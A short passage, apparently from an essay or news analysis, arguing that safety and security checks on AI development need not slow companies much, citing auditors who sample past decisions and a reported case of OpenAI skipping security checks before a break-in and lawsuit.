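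Each new layer may also slow engineers down. Some conflict between innovation and safety seems likely when a check is supposed to stop some launches, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters at the White House that there was none. The delay can be small, however. Internal auditors, for example, can sample past decisions without approving each new one. Going faster can also lose time later. According to Duball, company emails show that OpenAI executives called for faster model testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks. The investigation and lawsuit that followed the break-in have probably taken more of the company's time than those checks would have.
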